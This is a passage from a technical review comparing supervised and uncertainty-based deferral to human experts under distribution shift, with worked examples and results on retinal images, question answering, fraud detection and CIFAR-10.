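Some supervised rules learn from binary labels, with 1 for cases the system should defer and 0 for cases it should keep. The right label is obvious when only the model or only the expert is correct. When both are right or both are wrong, developers must choose a convention. Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, prove that no convention makes these labels sufficient to determine the optimal rule. For each convention, they construct two distributions that have the same label frequencies for every input but different optimal rules.

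Suppose all ties are labeled 0. In one distribution, the expert is always right and the model is right with probability 2/3. In the other, exactly one of them is right each time: the model with probability 2/3 and the expert with probability 1/3. A third of the labels are 1 in both distributions, but the system should always defer in the first and never in the second. Charusaie and Samadi state that using the wrong rule gives an error rate of 2/3 in both. In the first, the rate is actually 1/3, because a system that never defers makes only the model's errors.

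The ambiguity in the proposition arises because a binary label discards information. It does not depend on distribution shift, since training and deployment data come from the same distribution in each case, and it would remain with unlimited data. Charusaie and Samadi note that the model's loss and the expert's loss, kept separate, would be enough to find the optimal rule. The three-valued target that Jitkrittum and colleagues use also works here, since its average is 1/3 in the first distribution and −1/3 in the second.

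The proposition does not favour uncertainty-based deferral either. The model is right with probability 2/3 in both distributions, so even a perfect estimate of its confidence could not distinguish them. The proposition also implies that developers who monitor only the binary labels could miss a decline in the expert's performance. If that decline turned the first distribution into the second, new labels would look just like the old ones.

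### Learning to defer a camera

A deferral rule that relies on a shortcut can fail badly. Suppose a clinic trains a rule on 1,000 retinal photographs, and the model gets 100 of them wrong. One old camera took 200 of the photographs and accounts for 70 of the errors. The model is wrong on 35% of that camera's images and 3.75% of the rest, so the rule learns to defer every image from the old camera.

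This rule works well on the training distribution. If the expert is right on 95% of images, the gap is 0.30 for the old camera and slightly negative for the others. With a deferral cost of 0.1, no rule based on the camera alone does better. The system error falls from 10% to 4%, as in the earlier example with these counts, and a held-out set would show the same drop.

Now suppose the clinic repairs the old camera, while its other cameras begin to photograph patients from a population absent from the training data. The model makes 300 errors in the next 1,000 images, but only 10 are among the 200 images from the repaired camera. The rule still defers those 200 images, so it catches only 10 errors. Deferring 200 images at random would catch about 60.

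If the expert still gets 5% of deferred images wrong, that adds 10 errors, which offset the 10 model errors the rule catches. The system error is therefore 30%, the same as without deferral, whereas random deferral would reduce it to about 25%. The rule's AUROC for ranking the model's errors falls from 0.78 to 0.38, which is worse than chance. Its deferral rate remains 20%, so staff who monitored only the workload would see nothing unusual.

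An uncertainty-based rule would do better if the model became less confident on the new patients, but nothing in the example guarantees that it would. The example also depends on the deferral rule having learned to recognise the camera. If the rule had instead learned to recognise the camera's blur, it would have stopped deferring those images after the repair, but it might still not have deferred the new patients.

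The risk also depends on the rule's inputs. A one-stage network receives the whole image and can learn to recognise a camera from the image's colour or framing. The fitted rules of Jitkrittum and colleagues can use information about the camera only as far as it affects the model's probabilities, which makes them less prone to shortcuts.

### More quantities that can change

Unlike Chow's rule, the optimal rule also depends on e(x). Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) show in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that the optimal rule changes when the expert's accuracy does, even if the distribution of images and labels stays the same. The data and the expert's accuracy can also change together. Pearson (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, gives the example of fraud detection, where fraudsters adapt to the system while human reviewers change their decisions with experience.

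A rule that has more quantities to estimate is not always less robust. Suppose a blurry camera lowers both the model's and the expert's probability of being right by 0.3. The gap between the two probabilities stays the same, so a supervised rule that misses the blur still makes the right decision. An uncertainty-based rule that detects the blur may defer images on which the expert does no better than the model. If only the expert becomes less accurate, and by the same amount on every image, the supervised rule still ranks the cases correctly and only its threshold is wrong. The ranking gets worse when the gap changes more for some kinds of input than for others.

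One-stage training can make wrong deferral decisions more frequent, and it can also make them more harmful because the classifier itself depends on the deferral rule. In Mozannar and Sontag's example with two groups of cases, the classifier can concentrate on the smaller group because the expert handles the larger one. If a shift then causes the rule to keep cases from the larger group, the classifier must handle cases it hardly learned to solve. An ordinary classifier, trained on both groups, would probably do better on them.

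### Uncertainty estimates learn from the same data

Uncertainty estimates can also fail on shifted inputs, because they come from models trained on the same distribution as the deferral rule. Softmax confidence, for example, approximates m(x) only on that distribution. The model can also use shortcuts. If one camera photographed mostly sick patients, a classifier may confidently diagnose disease based on the camera, and its confidence will be misplaced when the camera moves to another clinic.

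Shift can harm both approaches, but it may harm a supervised deferral rule more than an uncertainty estimate. Every labelled image helps a classifier learn the class probabilities, including the images it classifies correctly, whereas a rule trained to predict errors depends heavily on the few images the classifier gets wrong. Those errors are also specific to one model and one dataset. Some uncertainty methods can respond to unfamiliar inputs, as when the members of an ensemble disagree, but a rule trained on in-distribution errors is not trained to do so. How much these differences favour uncertainty estimates depends on how the estimates behave under shift.

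Jitkrittum and colleagues list distribution shift among the conditions under which confidence fails and a supervised rule can help. In their experiment with frequent and rare classes, they varied how many of the 100 classes had the full 500 training images. Fitted rules gave little or no benefit over confidence when all 100 did. When only 50 or 25 did, the rule trained on the difference in correctness gave clear gains on the balanced test set, because it deferred images from the rare classes, which the larger model handled better.

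This is evidence against the general claim that supervised rules are more fragile, but it concerns label shift, where the classes are the same in training and testing. It also shows less about unforeseen shifts if the held-out images used to fit the rule had balanced classes, because those images would then match the test proportions. Jitkrittum and colleagues leave OOD inputs to future work.

### Training on some shifted data

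Developers can also give a supervised rule examples from outside the model's training distribution. Kamath, Jia and Liang (*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, 2020) tested this with BERT-base, a language model small and old by current standards. They trained it on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages whose answers appear in the passages. They then tested it on equal numbers of questions from SQuAD and from one of five other datasets, which included trivia and questions about news articles. The model correctly answered 81% of the SQuAD questions, but only 18% to 48% of those from the other datasets.

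Their supervised rule, which they call a calibrator, is a random forest that predicts whether the model's answer is right. It uses the passage length, the answer length and the five highest softmax probabilities. They trained one version on 3,200 SQuAD questions and another on 1,600 SQuAD questions plus 1,600 from a second dataset, which was never the one used in the test. They averaged the results over all 20 pairs of datasets.

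The table shows the share of questions that the system can answer with 80% or 90% of its answers correct. There is no expert, so the results cover only the questions the model answers. The dropout scores come from 30 runs of the model per question.

| Score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator, SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
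| Calibrator, SQuAD and another dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Variance over dropout runs | 24.5% | 15.4% |
| Mean confidence over dropout runs | 57.5% | 29.6% |
| Calibrator with dropout features, SQuAD only | 58.4% | 34.3% |
| Calibrator with dropout features, SQuAD and another dataset | 60.0% | 35.0% |
| Perfect ranking of the same answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Contrary to the argument against supervised rules, the calibrator trained only on SQuAD did better than softmax confidence on the shifted mixture. Adding training examples from a different shifted dataset improved it further. But mean confidence over dropout runs, which requires no deferral training, did slightly better than either calibrator without dropout features. The best results came from giving the calibrator the dropout scores as inputs. Using the variance of the dropout runs as the score did far worse than softmax confidence,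 so the choice of uncertainty score mattered more here than the choice between an uncertainty score and a supervised calibrator.

Softmax confidence did poorly mainly because the same score corresponded to different accuracy on different datasets. At a confidence of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% of the time on the other datasets, so a single threshold let it answer too many questions from those datasets. The calibrator had almost no advantage when the test questions all came from SQuAD or all came from other datasets. It helped by treating familiar and unfamiliar questions differently when both were present, as they often are in deployment.

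Passage length seems to have helped, since coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7% without it. Kamath and colleagues point out that longer passages contain more possible answers and that length varies greatly between datasets. Length may therefore partly identify the dataset, much as image features can identify a camera. Length still helped here because its relation to errors carried over well enough to the test datasets.

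Training on a dataset improved deferral most on similar datasets. For example, TriviaQA and SearchQA both use web snippets, and training on one improved deferral on the other. No dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Training on shifted data is therefore most useful when developers can roughly predict the kind of shift.

Later work by Charusaie and Samadi tries to encourage deferral on unfamiliar inputs more directly, with a constraint on the share of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs the model may answer. To apply it, developers need the ratio of the OOD density to the in-distribution density at each input, so they must specify or sample the OOD distribution they are worried about. The paper's experiments test fairness constraints but not this one.

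### Distance-aware deferral

Pearson adds an estimate of how common each input is in the training data. In the first of his two methods, a density model gives each input a score between 0 (unfamiliar) and 1 (familiar), and the system multiplies the classifier's logits by that score. On unfamiliar inputs, this shrinks the logits towards zero and makes the probabilities more even. The system also moves the expert's estimated logit towards the value for the expert's average accuracy in training.

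Suppose a classifier has a logit of 3, or a probability of 0.95, for a case on which the supervised rule gives the expert only a 0.5 probability of being right. An ordinary rule would leave the case to the classifier. If the density score is 0.1, the classifier's logit falls to 0.3, or a probability of 0.57. For an expert with an average accuracy of 0.85, the estimated probability of being right rises from 0.5 to 0.83, so the system now defers. This assumes that the expert is about as accurate on unfamiliar cases as on the training data, which may not be true of a reviewer facing a new type of fraud.

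The second method estimates the density of each class and uses held-out data to set a hard threshold for each. An input that falls below the threshold for every class goes to the human expert with the highest average accuracy among those with capacity left. A supervised rule decides the remaining cases.

Pearson tested both methods on synthetic bank-account applications. An alert model first flagged suspicious applications, about 12% of which were fraudulent. He trained the deferral rules on flagged cases from three months, validated them on the next month and tested them on the month after. He corrupted 20% of the test cases by adding random noise to numerical features, switching categorical features, or both. The table gives the cost per 100 cases with five simulated experts who received 40% of the cases, counting a missed fraud as 1 and a false alarm as 0.056.

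| Noise | Supervised rule | Density threshold only | Supervised rule with density scores | Supervised rule with density cut-off | Random deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical features | 5.07 | 5.36 | 4.93 | 5.06 | 5.25 |
| Categorical features | 5.07 | 5.23 | 4.80 | 4.81 | 5.31 |
| All features, low | 5.55 | 5.39 | 5.17 | 5.18 | 5.70 |
| All features, medium | 5.84 | 5.71 | 5.41 | 5.25 | 6.04 |
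| All features, high | 5.89 | 5.75 | 5.48 | 4.83 | 6.08 |

Comparing the supervised rule with the density threshold comes close to testing the original hypothesis, since the density threshold is a form of uncertainty-based deferral. Their confidence intervals overlap in all five rows, but Pearson also ran 500 scenarios with different numbers of experts, deferral rates and amounts of training data. With the three milder types of noise and deferral rates of 40% or 50%, the supervised rule did better about 94% of the time. With medium or high noise, the density threshold did better about 78% of the time. These results support the hypothesis for strong shifts and contradict it for mild ones.

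The reversal may occur because, at a deferral rate of 40%, a density threshold that finds all the corrupted cases must also defer an equal number of clean ones, and it chooses those for being unusual rather than for being likely errors. A supervised rule chooses clean cases better, but its estimates deteriorate on corrupted ones. In most scenarios, noise reduced the AUROC for predicting whether the experts were right, and adding the density scores almost eliminated the difference between noisy and clean data. This is direct evidence that a supervised rule's predictions of expert correctness can fail under shift, and that developers can repair some of the damage without labeled shifted data.

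The experiment has three limitations. The density threshold sent cases to randomly chosen experts, while the three strategies with a supervised rule considered the experts' accuracy, so part of the density threshold's disadvantage may come from choosing worse experts. The experts were simulated, with errors that followed a formula based on the case's features and the alert model's score, so their accuracy on corrupted records is weak evidence of how human reviewers would perform. Finally, the experiment used random noise, which is easier to detect by density than a shift in which fraudsters deliberately make their applications look ordinary.

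## Whether uncertainty still tracks error on shifted inputs

Uncertainty-based deferral relies on a model becoming less certain where it starts to fail. On shifted inputs, uncertainty has to rise more on the ones the model gets wrong than on the ones it gets right. If a new camera makes a model less certain about every image by the same amount, the deferral rule defers more images but is no better at picking out the wrong answers.

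### Why uncertainty should rise

All the networks in a deep ensemble learn from the same labelled examples, so they give similar answers near the training data. Training doesn't force them to agree far from that data. Suppose a dense patch and a sharp edge always occur together in the training images, and one network relies on the patch while another relies on the edge. They agree on every training image, but a scanner that blurs the edge makes them disagree. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, call this the usual explanation for why ensembles have higher uncertainty on OOD data, and then test it.

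Methods that sample a network's weights work in a similar way. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the pixels near the border are always black, with value zero. The network multiplies each pixel by a weight, so the weights on these pixels never affect its answers during training, and the data contain no information about them. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) proves that an exact Bayesian network therefore draws these weights from its prior, the distribution chosen before training. If a shifted image has bright pixels near the border, each draw of the weights responds to them differently.

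Distance-aware models lower their confidence directly. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, analyse radial basis function (RBF) networks, whose logit for class k is

f_k(x) = Σ α_kl × exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²).

The sum runs over the training examples x_l. Each term is largest at its own example and shrinks towards zero with distance. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, so the softmax gives each of the K classes a probability near 1/K. Hein and colleagues prove that every probability is within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies

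r² ≥ (1/γ) × log(A / log(1 + Kε)),

where A measures how strongly the weights α differ between classes. With two classes, γ = 1 and A = 10, both probabilities lie between 0.45 and 0.55 at any distance above 2.16. Pearson's density score, which shrinks a classifier's logits on unfamiliar inputs, has a similar effect.

However, distance from the training data is an imperfect guide to error. A new scanner can move every image away from that data without changing many answers, and an ambiguous image can lie close to many training examples. It is also hard to estimate how familiar an image is. Hein and colleagues cite reports that models of image density can assign high density to images outside the classes they were trained on.

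### ReLU networks far from the data

Most image classifiers are not distance-aware. Many use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions. Within one region the same units are active. An active unit passes its input on unchanged and an inactive one outputs zero, so all the layers together reduce to one linear function per class:

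f_k(x) = v_k · x + a_k.

Now multiply an input x by a growing factor t, which moves it away from the origin in a straight line. The regions are convex and finite in number, so the line eventually enters one region and never leaves it. From then on, the lead of class k over class r is

f_k(tx) − f_r(tx) = t × (v_k − v_r) · x + (a_k − a_r).

Let k be the class with the largest v_k · x. Its lead over every other class grows in proportion to t, and its softmax probability approaches 1. Hein and colleagues prove that this happens for almost every direction, provided no two classes have identical weights v in the region. They consider this condition very weak for a normally trained network.

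With two classes and a logit lead of 0.5t − 1 for class k, the confidence is 0.50 at t = 2, 0.73 at t = 4, 0.98 at t = 10 and 0.9999 at t = 20. It rises this way whether or not class k is correct. Temperature scaling, a standard calibration method that divides all logits by a constant, only slows the rise. A threshold on the softmax confidence would keep these high-confidence inputs and defer some familiar ones.

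An ensemble is less exposed to this problem because, far from the data, its uncertainty depends entirely on whether its members disagree. Each network approaches full confidence in some class, so the average confidence approaches the share of networks that predict the most common class. If ten networks split six to four, the average confidence is 0.6 and the variance of their outputs is 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25. If all ten predict the same class, the average confidence is 1 and the variance is zero.

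The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit, so, as Hein and colleagues point out, it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. It is a more direct concern for data such as transaction amounts or laboratory values. For images, it shows that the architecture does not guarantee that confidence falls with distance, so whether confidence falls on a particular kind of shifted image has to be tested.

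As a remedy, Hein and colleagues fill half of each training batch with noise images, made of random pixels or shuffled pixels from photographs, and train the network to give every class the same probability on them. A stronger version first searches near each noise image for the input on which the network is most confident, and trains on that instead. They report that this lowers confidence on unrelated photographs as well as on noise. An uncertainty estimate trained this way has learned from artificial OOD examples, so it shares one of the advantages of Kamath and colleagues' supervised calibrator.

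### When weight samples diverge too much

Disagreement between weight samples can also make predictions less accurate. Izmailov and colleagues tested Bayesian networks using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that samples weights almost exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, averaging the sampled networks' predictions was over five percentage points more accurate than using a single ordinary network. On strongly pixelated versions of the photographs, the average's accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the single network.

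The border pixels of MNIST help explain the reversal. Suppose nine of them brighten to a value of 1, and their weights come from a prior with a standard deviation of 1. Together they add a random amount with a standard deviation of 3 to the input of each first-layer unit. If a unit's input was zero before, it is now negative in half of the draws, where the unit outputs zero, and positive in the rest, where the unit passes it on. The unit's average output rises from 0 to about 1.2, so averaging over draws does not cancel the effects of the random weights.

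Ordinary training penalizes large weights, which shrinks the weights on border pixels to zero because they don't improve the fit. The trained network then ignores those pixels, whatever their values. Izmailov and colleagues extend the result from black pixels to any linear combination of inputs that is constant in the training data. Noise tends to break such regularities and did the most damage, while rotating or shifting a digit tends to preserve them. Under two MNIST corruptions, fog and changed brightness, one version of the Bayesian network did no better than guessing, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy.

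Deep ensembles, SWAG and Monte Carlo dropout largely avoid the problem because they are built from ordinary training runs. The same is true of the less compute-intensive kind of Bayesian network that fits a simple distribution to the weights. Wundram and Baumgartner used this kind, so the 44% result is not evidence against their network.

If every network in an ensemble gives a weight of zero to the same pixels, none of them responds when those pixels change, so their disagreement does not rise and cannot prompt deferral. This is harmless if the pixels are irrelevant to the answer, but not if they show a sign of disease that never appeared in training. An exact Bayesian network does respond to such changes, but it makes more errors. Disagreement among its posterior samples might make those errors easy to defer, but Izmailov and colleagues compared accuracy, not how well uncertainty ranked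 the errors.

They also propose a prior with little variance in directions in which the training data do not vary. This made the Bayesian network competitive with deep ensembles, although it was still worse than a single network on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast. The prior works by making the draws less sensitive to those directions, so it presumably also removes some of the disagreement that would signal a shift.

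### What ensemble disagreement adds

Abe and colleagues tested whether networks in an ensemble disagree more on OOD data than their individual uncertainty would predict. They measure the uncertainty of a prediction as U = 1 − Σ p(i)², which is zero when one class has all the probability. As with entropy, an ensemble's uncertainty splits into two parts:

U of the average prediction = variance between networks + average U of the networks.

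If one network gives two classes the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.5 and 0.5, their values of U are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. The average prediction is 0.7 and 0.3, and its U is 0.42. The 0.08 difference between 0.42 and 0.34 is the variance of the networks' probabilities, summed over the two classes.

Abe and colleagues trained thirteen five-network ensembles, ten on CIFAR-10 and three on the larger ImageNet collection. The shifted test sets contained the same classes as the training data, but the photographs were newly collected, came from another source or had artificial corruptions. The variance among the networks' predictions was higher on the shifted images. But when the researchers compared shifted and unshifted images on which the individual networks were equally uncertain, the variance was almost the same. The differences were a few percentage points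 or not statistically significant. The networks disagreed more on shifted images because each network was individually less certain about them.

The ensembles' uncertainty did rise, so these results do not show that ensembles lack useful uncertainty. They show that the rise does not require a mechanism that a single network lacks. The test also does not settle whether disagreement would help with deferral. Of two images with the same average uncertainty, the one with more disagreement may be more likely to be wrong, and comparing average disagreement would not reveal this.

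Abe and colleagues then compared an ensemble of four small networks with one wider network of nearly equal performance. The ensemble and the wider network improved over one small network on largely the same images. Across many architectures, ensembles and single networks also showed the same relation between performance on unshifted data and performance on shifted data. A study that compares an ensemble with a single network trained to defer may therefore measure the benefit of a better classifier more than that of a better deferral score.

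An earlier benchmark appears to contradict this. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, doubled the number of filters in their single networks to test whether ensembles did well only because they were larger. The wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated under medium and strong shifts. The two results are compatible because Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble with a larger network that matched its performance, and doubling the filters does not guarantee such a match.

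### Agreement on a wrong answer

Disagreement cannot reveal an error that all the networks share. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, which studies models that outline blood vessels in retinal photographs, explains how this happens with dropout. Suppose a model gives a pixel a 0.05 probability of belonging to a vessel. Thirty dropout runs might give values between 0.03 and 0.08. They all classify the pixel as background and hardly disagree, even if it belongs to a thin vessel that the model has missed. The runs also overlap heavily, since at a dropout rate of 0.3 any two of them share about half of the network's units.

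Test-time augmentation produces more varied predictions by changing the input instead of the network. The segmentation study flips or rotates the photograph in six ways, reverses the change in each output, and measures how much the outputs vary. On unshifted images, this score ranked errors with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.722 for dropout. Rotating a vessel changes which filters in the network respond to it, and this matters on vessel edges and thin vessels, where most of the errors were. The paper does not compare the two methods on shifted images, so it is unclear whether the advantage lasts under a shift.

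Sharing layers also limits how much a model's predictions can disagree. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) combined five separately trained final layers on top of one fixed network. On unshifted images, the average AUROC for detecting errors was 0.854, compared with 0.851 for a single final layer. All five received the same features, so anything the shared layers failed to represent was missing from every prediction. Wundram and Baumgartner applied dropout only after the final pooling layer, so their method has the same limitation.

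### Measurements under shift

Most early evidence is about calibration. Ovadia and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on 16 types of corruption at five strengths. Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the shift grew stronger. Ensembles were the best calibrated under strong shifts, and five networks were enough for most of the benefit. Temperature scaling worked well on unshifted images but much less well as the shift grew. These results mainly concern whether a threshold set before the shift still corresponds to the same error rate. The study also found that ensembles and dropout were more accurate than a single network on high-confidence predictions, which is more relevant to whether uncertainty still ranks inputs by their chance of error.

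In MNIST experiments by Ovadia and colleagues, a Bayesian network with a simple fitted distribution had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits but made the fewest confident errors on rotated and displaced ones. Izmailov and colleagues later got different results, so Bayesian methods vary widely in how they behave under shift. When Ovadia and colleagues gave the networks letters instead of digits, so that no answer could be right, most methods still made confident predictions.

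More recent studies directly measure how well uncertainty ranks errors. Kalita and Singh tested 14 publicly available CIFAR-10 networks on 19 types of corruption. They tested a second group of networks, which had pretrained features and a newly trained final layer, on six types. The segmentation study added noise and blur to retinal photographs and applied its model, without retraining, to two other collections, STARE and CHASE_DB1. The last column gives the share of the margin above chance that disappeared.

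| Task and shift | AUROC before | AUROC after | Margin above chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, public networks, 19 corruptions | 0.920 | 0.835 | 20% |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained features, 6 corruptions | 0.883 | 0.815 | 18% |
| Retinal vessels, mild noise and blur | 0.765 | 0.648 | 44% |
| Retinal vessels, strong noise and blur | 0.765 | 0.655 | 42% |
| Retinal vessels, STARE photographs | 0.850 | 0.846 | 1% |
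| Retinal vessels, CHASE_DB1 photographs | 0.850 | 0.835 | 4% |

In every row, uncertainty still ranks errors better than chance, but how much the ranking worsens varies widely. The STARE and CHASE_DB1 results are the most encouraging, because these photographs come from different equipment and patients, including children. The Dice score fell from 0.791 to about 0.727 on both, while the ranking hardly changed.

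The results with noise and blur are weaker than the paper suggests. It reports that AUROC fell by 14% under strong shift, compared with 75% for the Dice score. The 14% is measured from an AUROC of zero, but an uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5. The uncertainty's margin above 0.5 shrank by 42%, which is still smaller than the fall in the Dice score but much closer to it.

The effect on deferral was even larger under the mild shift. When the segmentation study deferred the most uncertain pixels in each image, the error rate on the remaining pixels fell by 45.6% without a shift, 7.9% with mild noise and blur, and 25.0% with strong noise and blur. If the rule deferred a quarter of the pixels, as in the paper's main experiment, it caught about 59% of the errors without a shift, 31% under the mild shift and 44% under the strong one. Deferring the same number at random would catch 25%.

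The paper attributes the weak result under strong shift to the large number of wrong pixels. That cannot be the whole explanation, since deferral did worse under the mild shift, where the Dice score was higher (0.517, versus 0.186 under the strong shift). The two AUROCs are almost equal, so they don't explain the difference. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so a score can rank errors reasonably well overall while placing few of them among the most uncertain quarter.

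All of these retinal figures are imprecise. The main test set has only 20 photographs, and the paper gives two different AUROCs, 0.722 and 0.838, for dropout with 30 runs on unshifted images. The gap between them is as large as the drop under strong noise and blur. When the researchers divided the training photographs in five different ways, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.83. The CIFAR-10 results come from far more data, but the photographs are small and the corruptions are artificial. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* found an almost constant AUROC on corrupted ImageNet photographs, which suggests that the drop in AUROC also depends on the dataset and the method.

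Every answer is wrong on images from new classes, so a useful confidence score should be lower for these images than for familiar ones. Kalita and Singh tested their CIFAR-10 networks on photographs of house numbers and on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs with different classes. Softmax confidence separated the house numbers from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.890, and the CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 0.853. A distance-aware score, based on how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes, reached 0.889 and 0.801. It therefore had no advantage on either collection, although distance-aware scores are designed for unfamiliar inputs.

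### Errors that remain confident

An average over many corruptions can hide the cases in which confidence fails. In Kalita and Singh's tests, noise caused the most overconfidence, with average confidence exceeding accuracy by 0.38. At that gap, a network with an average confidence of 0.85 would be right only 47% of the time. Some of this overconfidence would affect only the threshold, but noise also made the ranking of errors worse. The margin between the top two classes, which normally ranks errors about as well as softmax confidence, had an AUROC of only 0.753 under noise.

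Label shift can produce confident errors without changing the images. Kalita and Singh trained networks on retinal scans of which 8% showed drusen (deposits under the retina) and tested them on scans of which 25% did. One network recognised only 12% of the drusen scans. To measure how stable its answers were, they made six small changes to each scan, such as adding slight noise or blur. The wrong answers for drusen scans changed no more often than other answers.

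Removing 98% of the training images from two classes created the same kind of shift on CIFAR-10. The share of test images from these classes that the network classified correctly fell from 77% to 9%. But the small changes left 82% of its answers for these images unchanged, compared with 87% before. A rule that defers unstable answers would therefore miss most of the network's errors on these two classes.

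Correcting for the class proportions helps, as expected from Bayes' rule. With the true test proportions, the networks recognised 53% of drusen scans on average instead of 14%, and the gap between the stability and the accuracy of their answers shrank by about 40%. With proportions estimated from unlabelled scans, the gap shrank by only about 15%. The correction may also fail if the scanner changes at the same time.

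Attacks can make a network less confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. Kalita and Singh changed each pixel by at most 2/255 of its range, in the direction that made the networks most likely to err. On a mixture of original and attacked images, softmax confidence detected errors with an AUROC of 0.32, so deferring answers below a confidence threshold would mostly defer correct ones. Checking whether answers changed under small perturbations gave an AUROC of 0.87. Attackers can also aim for answers that are stable under those perturbations. With slightly larger pixel changes, these attacks made images look more stable than ordinary ones, but their success rate fell from 98% to 6%.

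Rabanser shows that developers can alter uncertainty scores to hide errors, or to deny some people service, while keeping accuracy high.

### Checking whether an answer is stable

The perturbation checks raise the question of when stability reveals something that confidence does not. Kalita and Singh prove that a perturbation can change an answer only if

lead of the top class ≤ √2 × size of the change in the logits,

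where the size is the ordinary Euclidean length. For example, a change of size 2 can lower the top logit by at most 1.41 while raising its rival by 1.41, which removes a lead of up to 2.83. An answer with a lead of 3 cannot change.

The lead is already visible in the original output, so stability adds information only if right and wrong answers with the same lead respond differently to the perturbation. On unshifted images they hardly did. Among images with similar leads, the size of the change predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515. A score based on stability did worse than softmax confidence for every group of networks, and it took seven runs of the network instead of one.

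Noise is different because blurring reduces it. If an answer changes when the image is blurred, the noise probably caused the original answer. Under noise, a score based only on blurring reached an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the lead. Here, uncertainty from one source remains useful after uncertainty from another has deteriorated, but it works because the perturbation happens to match the shift.

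Kalita and Singh also trained a supervised model to predict errors from confidence and stability. On noisy images, adding the stability features raised its AUROC by 0.13 when the training data included labelled examples of the same corruption, and by 0.067 when it included examples of other kinds of noise. The gain fell to 0.002 when the training data contained every family of corruption except noise, and was 0.009 with unshifted data only. When the training data contained every family except blur, adding the stability features lowered the AUROC on blurred images by 0.046.

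The predictor thus learned a relation between stability and error that held for familiar shifts but not for new ones, as one would expect from the argument against supervised deferral. But these figures compare supervised predictors with and without the additional features, so they do not show that a supervised predictor based on confidence alone would do worse under shift than a simple threshold on confidence.

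## Comparisons on images

Wundram and Baumgartner designed their glaucoma study to test whether uncertainty-based deferral is more robust to distribution shift than supervised deferral, and they conclude that it is. Two other sets of experiments on images suggest otherwise. In a benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, a supervised confidence score lost about as much ranking quality under shift as softmax confidence did. In an experiment by Jitkrittum and colleagues, the advantage of a supervised rule over softmax confidence grew as the class proportions shifted.

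### The glaucoma study

The glaucoma study uses images from AIROGS, a public challenge on glaucoma screening. The dataset has 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, of which about 3% show glaucoma. Wundram and Baumgartner used 70% of the images for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing, so the test set has about 10,100 images, about 300 of them with glaucoma.

All seven methods use a ResNet50, a standard network for classifying images. The two supervised methods are a network trained with the one-stage logarithmic loss at a constant cost and the two-stage method of Liu and colleagues. The other five put a threshold on the uncertainty of a softmax output, an ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout, SWAG or a Bayesian network.

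To create a shift, Wundram and Baumgartner added Gaussian noise or Gaussian blur to the test images, each at five strengths. They also considered adding realistic artefacts, but AIROGS is so varied that most of these already occur in the training images.

The classifiers differ considerably even before any deferral. In the table below, AUC measures how well the predicted probabilities separate glaucoma from healthy images, not how well uncertainty ranks errors. The last column is calculated from the two before it, assuming that 3% of images show glaucoma.

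| Method | AUC | Healthy images right | Glaucoma images right | Errors per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.810 | 93.8% | 53.2% | 74 |
| Ensemble | 0.852 | 97.6% | 49.4% | 38 |
| Dropout | 0.827 | 88.5% | 64.6% | 122 |
| SWAG | 0.838 | 84.8% | 70.5% | 156 |
| Bayesian network | 0.799 | 95.8% | 39.0% | 59 |
| One-stage supervised | 0.836 | 85.0% | 64.3% | 156 |
| Two-stage supervised | 0.818 | 98.1% | 44.2% | 35 |

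SWAG makes about four times as many errors as the ensemble, but it recognises far more of the glaucoma images. This raises its balanced accuracy, because at a prevalence of 3% one missed case of glaucoma counts as much as 32 false alarms. That weighting may be sensible for screening, but it means the methods' deferral curves start from classifiers that make very different kinds of error.

On unshifted images, both supervised rules deferred images that the classifier got wrong when the deferral rate was low. One rule got worse beyond a deferral rate of about 15%, and the other beyond about 40%. Small changes in the cost parameter caused large changes in the deferral rate, so Wundram and Baumgartner obtained few data points at high deferral rates.

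For three of the uncertainty methods (softmax, SWAG and the Bayesian network), balanced accuracy on the kept images rose as the system deferred more, as it should. For dropout, it fell steadily. Wundram and Baumgartner do not say whether it rose or fell for the ensemble, which had the highest AUC.

Blur had little effect on most methods. Noise degraded results more, and only SWAG and the Bayesian network still behaved as expected. SWAG performed best overall, and dropout performed worst among the uncertainty methods. Lowering the penalty for deferral sometimes reduced the one-stage rule's deferral rate on shifted images. The two-stage rule lost accuracy on noisy images at every deferral rate, which means it tended to defer images the classifier had right. Wundram and Baumgartner report similar behaviour at all five corruption strengths.

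### A shortcut that balanced accuracy penalises

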